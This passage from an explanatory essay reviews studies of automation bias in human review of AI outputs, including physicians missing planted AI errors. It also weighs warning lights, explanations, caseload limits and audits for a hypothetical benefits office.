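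*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) came closer to professional work. In this study, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy after every ten sounds, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. For the last ten, the picture of each sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

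Half the physicians classified each sound before they saw the AI's answer and could then change their minds. The other half saw the AI's answer first. Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, when it was 52% for physicians who judged first and 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

The physicians who judged each sound before seeing the AI's answer gave first answers that stayed about as accurate throughout, so the sounds had not become harder. In the last three blocks, these physicians were more accurate before they saw the AI's answer than afterwards. Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned at the end that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

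It is safer to conclude from the last block that judging first did not help than that it did harm. The groups differed by about one sound in ten for each physician, and a t-test on the published averages for that block gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the difference could be due to chance. The AI also failed faster and more completely than most real systems would, and the physicians had no other information about the patient's condition.

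Making an independent judgement first may have given so little protection because physicians who did so became less sure of their first answers, even though those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% made physicians doubt themselves instead of the AI when the two disagreed.

Earlier studies in Romeo and Conti's review had mixed results on whether people should form their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Agudo and colleagues found that people who saw an AI's assessment first were more likely to adopt it when it was wrong. Cabitza and colleagues found that people who judged first sometimes clung to their own answer or later trusted the AI too much.

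Recording a caseworker's first answer before she sees the software's may still be worthwhile for other reasons. A benefits office could see how often she gives up a correct judgement, which it can't tell from her final decisions alone. Regular practice at judging without help may also preserve her skills. But deciding every claim and then reconsidering it takes longer.

### A warning light for doubtful advice

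The physicians in the heart-sound study knew only the AI's average accuracy, which was badly out of date by the second block. Reviewers might do better with a warning about the specific output they are checking.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested both kinds of information together in a trial that randomly assigned 72 physicians to two groups. All had at least ten hours of training in language models, according to FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*. They worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured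 traffic light. The rating and the light came from the average judgement of three language models from different families.

The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the general figure from that of the traffic light. The heart-sound study gives some reason to attribute the effect to the traffic light, since a high general figure did not protect the physicians in that study and may have misled them.

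The planted errors may have made the light look more effective than it would be in a hospital. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's advice, so there was no particular reason to expect the same mistakes from other models. When a difficult case leads ChatGPT to make its own mistake, it may mislead the other models too, and the light may then be green even though the advice is wrong.

The light is itself automated advice, so people can also trust it too much. Suppose a benefits office uses a model that is wrong on 500 of 10,000 claims, and adds a second system that shows a red light when it suspects an error. The light turns red for 400 of the wrong decisions and 950 of the right ones. A caseworker who reads only those 1,350 files has far less work, and about 30% of the files she reads contain an error. But she will miss the 100 errors with a green light. If the second system tends to fail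 on the same claims as the first, she might miss 350, and the green light would make her less likely to look for them.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations of a model's answers, which should help reviewers spot faulty reasoning, often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. In one study they reviewed, maps highlighting suspicious areas on mammograms helped radiologists when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong.

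Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offer a reason for such results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, people have little reason to check it. An explanation should reduce over-reliance only when it makes checking much easier than doing the task themselves.

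In five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's suggested exit, while others also saw its route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the drawn route went through a wall. Seeing the route made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit in small and medium mazes, but they did so less often in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Explanations also helped more when they were easier to follow, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for accuracy.

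The mazes were an unusually favourable case, because every wrong answer came with visible proof that it was wrong. Explanations in practice often lack such proof. If the benefits software flags an undeclared job and links to the payslip on page 14, the caseworker can check the claim in seconds. A chart showing how much each feature added to the score doesn't help much, because she still has to read the whole file to judge whether the claimant is honest.

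A study of radiologists seems more encouraging. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, which newer models have overtaken. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

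Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time when they saw the model's step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw little or no explanation, although Spitzer and colleagues conclude that this reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Radiologists made this mistake much more often when they saw a list of five possible diagnoses, following a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time. A list may discourage people from considering anything that isn't on it.

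Some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may have come from better advice, since the model diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly in that format and 15 in the plain one. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for the advice's accuracy, but it was not statistically significant on the cases where every format was equally right or wrong. The step-by-step format produced only four wrong diagnoses, too few to show much about how well such explanations expose errors.

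### A warning about bias

An explanation can also warn people that a system may treat some groups unfairly. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings with 48 members of the American public, who decided whether to grant parole to imaginary candidates. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with AI advice, and some with AI advice and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The advice was right half the time, and the researchers generated the charts at random.

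They measured unfairness by the gap in each participant's accuracy between groups, regardless of which group came out ahead. The gaps shrank when participants had AI advice, and shrank further when they also had the chart. But participants decided more cases in those conditions, and gaps of this kind shrink with more cases even if nobody becomes fairer. The "expected by chance" row shows the average gap for someone who has no bias and is right 60% of the time.

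| | Alone (8 cases) | With AI (16 cases) | With AI and chart (32 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap between Black and white candidates, in points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy gap between men and women, in points | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected by chance, in points | about 27 | about 19 | about 14 |
| Overall accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

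Daish and colleagues report that the different numbers of cases had no significant effect in a simulation before the experiment. But the measured gaps are no larger than chance would produce, so they aren't evidence that the chart made anyone fairer. With the chart, participants were right more often when they refused parole, but their overall accuracy did not improve. The chart also didn't significantly change how often participants agreed with the AI, and they found the system harder to use with it.

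A simpler warning, that the AI can make mistakes, may be more useful. In a hiring study by Kupfer and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti describe, people given this warning checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly, and more thorough checking improved their decisions. Stressing their responsibility had no significant effect on how thoroughly they checked, but this is a weaker measure than making people explain their decisions to someone, which reduced errors in several of the earlier experiments on accountability.

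### Finding out what the reviewer lacks

Before choosing a remedy, an organisation needs to know why its reviewers miss errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for this. To notice a problem, a reviewer must have access to the relevant information, detect the problem among everything else on the screen, and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she needs the skill, authority and willingness to act, and an action that is practical and addresses the problem.

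Each gap needs a different remedy. If the bank's letter is missing from the caseworker's screen, a course on automation bias won't help her find it. If the letter is on page 38 of 40, a better layout might help. If she reads it and still approves the refusal because her manager dislikes overrides, she needs protection from her manager when she overrides the system.

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into three layers. In the *real-time layer*, the caseworker corrects individual decisions. In the *systemic layer*, someone looks for patterns across many decisions and can retrain or redesign the system. In the *compliance layer*, someone enforces legal and contractual duties. The heart-sound study shows why the systemic layer matters, since most of the physicians failed to notice a collapse in the AI's accuracy that a routine test could have revealed. If a hospital ran 50 recordings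 with known diagnoses through the AI each night, it could expect about five errors at 90% accuracy and 20 at 60%.

The framework came out of a research seminar, and nobody has shown in a trial that it reduces errors. When its developers applied it to a hiring system, they found that two people shared formal responsibility for oversight, a weakness because each might have left the checking to the other.

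### Fewer files, chosen better

Duke Health's *Comment* lists four conditions for meaningful oversight: time, knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people who had longer to study a problem before seeing the AI's answer trusted their own judgement more. Those who had less time to decide after seeing it followed the AI more closely. The effect varied between tasks, and people resisted the AI better on spatial reasoning problems.

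Limiting caseloads is the most direct way to provide that time, but it is expensive. If a proper check takes six minutes, the earlier caseload of 300 decisions a day requires about 30 hours of work, enough to occupy nearly four caseworkers. The office also has to drop any target that undermines the limit. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly, as Cigna's monthly scorecard of its doctors' speed might have done.

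If the office can't afford four caseworkers, it can choose which files one caseworker reads. Suppose 15 of the 300 decisions are wrong. A random selection of 80 files would contain about four errors. If the software can identify its 80 least certain decisions, and these contain nine errors, the caseworker could catch more than twice as many in the same time. About one file in nine would contain an error instead of one in twenty, which should also help her stay alert.

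The six confident errors would go out without review. The honest claimant who scored 82 might be among them, because her score is too far above the threshold of 70 for the software to treat it as borderline. The office could also give the reviewer ten randomly chosen files a day, to find out what kinds of mistakes are going unreviewed. It could send the reviewer certain kinds of claim whatever their score, such as those from people who have just moved.

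A caseworker who finds an error needs to be able to correct it without being penalised. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends structured override procedures and says that overseers must have the authority and technical means to adapt a system or switch it off. A procedure can easily make matters worse if it applies only when caseworkers disagree with the system, like the written justification required of Polish job counsellors. The office could ask for a one-line reason for every approval and override, and have a colleague examine a sample of both. It could also promise not to discipline anyone for a reasoned override that turns out to be wrong. Caseworkers would probably then make more overrides, including more mistaken ones, so the office would need to track both.

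### Practice cases and second readers

An office that plants known errors to test whether a sign-off is decorative can also use those errors to train caseworkers, if it tells them immediately which ones they caught and missed. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then tells screeners whether they spotted them. The opinion piece *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) proposes planting errors for reviewers of AI decisions, measuring how many they catch, and setting thresholds at which the machine must defer to a person.

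The evidence that such feedback works comes from related tasks. Detection improved after feedback in both the visual search and coding experiments described earlier, but false alarms also rose in the visual search. A caseworker could likewise find more planted errors but also reverse more correct decisions, so the office should include correct decisions in the practice cases and give her feedback on those too.

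A second person can also catch errors the first one misses, if the two work separately. In Skitka's experiment, students who monitored a computer aid in pairs did no better than those who worked alone, and the hiring example shows how shared responsibility can weaken both checks. The second person should therefore decide without seeing the first person's decision.

The software can also act as the second reader. Participants in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, a study of AI safety in healthcare, worried that people might have to watch AI constantly. They saw more promise in having AI check clinicians' own readings of scans in the background. In the benefits office, the caseworker would decide each claim without seeing a flag or a score, and the software would then point out any decision that differed from its own result.

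The office should probably not ask the same caseworker to settle those disagreements, because the heart-sound physicians often gave up correct answers when they had to do so. Instead, a colleague could decide each disputed claim without knowing which answer came from the software. In the earlier example of unrelated mistakes, the software is wrong on 50 of 1,000 claims and the caseworker on 100. They disagree on about 140 claims and make the same mistake on about five. If the colleague decides 90% of the disputed claims correctly, about 14 will still be wrong. Adding the five shared mistakes gives about 19 errors, compared with 50 for the software alone.

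This requires people to make 1,140 decisions for every 1,000 claims, which takes 114 hours at six minutes per decision. The benefit would shrink if the caseworker and the software made the same mistakes, or if the disputed claims were so hard that the colleague got them wrong too.

### Doing without the reviewer

The office could also stop having people check individual decisions and spend the money on testing, audits and appeals. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal like this by a scholar named Price. Developers would have to test medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts would later check random samples of its work. Price argues that systems that work safely this way would depend less on overstretched clinicians and could bring medical expertise to more people.

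*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* cites critics of human review who say that a reviewer adds noise when the software is better at the task. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI was right 90% of the time, but the physicians using it were right 81% of the time. The radiologists who worked with GPT-4 also did worse on average than the model alone.

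But the physicians were still right 58% of the time in the last block, when the AI was always wrong. On these figures, review loses about nine correct answers per 100 cases when the AI works well and adds 58 when it fails completely. Review would therefore improve overall accuracy only if the AI failed completely on more than about 13% of cases. A hospital that tested its AI every night should discover such a failure long before it affected that many cases, so testing could replace much of the protection the physicians provided.

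Testing is less useful for detecting small or gradual failures. Suppose the benefits office audits 500 of its 10,000 monthly decisions. At six minutes each, this takes 50 hours, compared with 1,000 hours to review them all. If the error rate rises from 1% to 10%, the auditors will find about 50 errors instead of five and will almost certainly notice the change. If it rises only to 2%, they will find about ten, which could be due to chance.

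Audits also need staff who know what to look for. Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* describes an algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania's health system that predicts which cancer patients are likely to die, to remind doctors to discuss treatment wishes with them. A routine technical check revealed that the algorithm had deteriorated. An office that removes its reviewers to save money may be tempted to cut such checks too.

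The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them (BMJ Future Health, 2026). That recommendation doesn't show that approval makes patients safer, but a hospital that ignores it would need good evidence of its own. In the EU, a benefits office that removed its caseworkers would also be subject to the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions.

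Audits do little for people whose files nobody samples. At an error rate of 1%, the office makes 100 wrong decisions a month and its auditors find about five. Anyone else who wrongly loses money has to appeal, and Cigna's estimate suggests that few would. The office could make appealing easier by explaining each refusal and letting claimants respond with a single click or phone call. It could also keep paying claimants until a person has decided their appeals, though some fraudsters would then receive money for longer.
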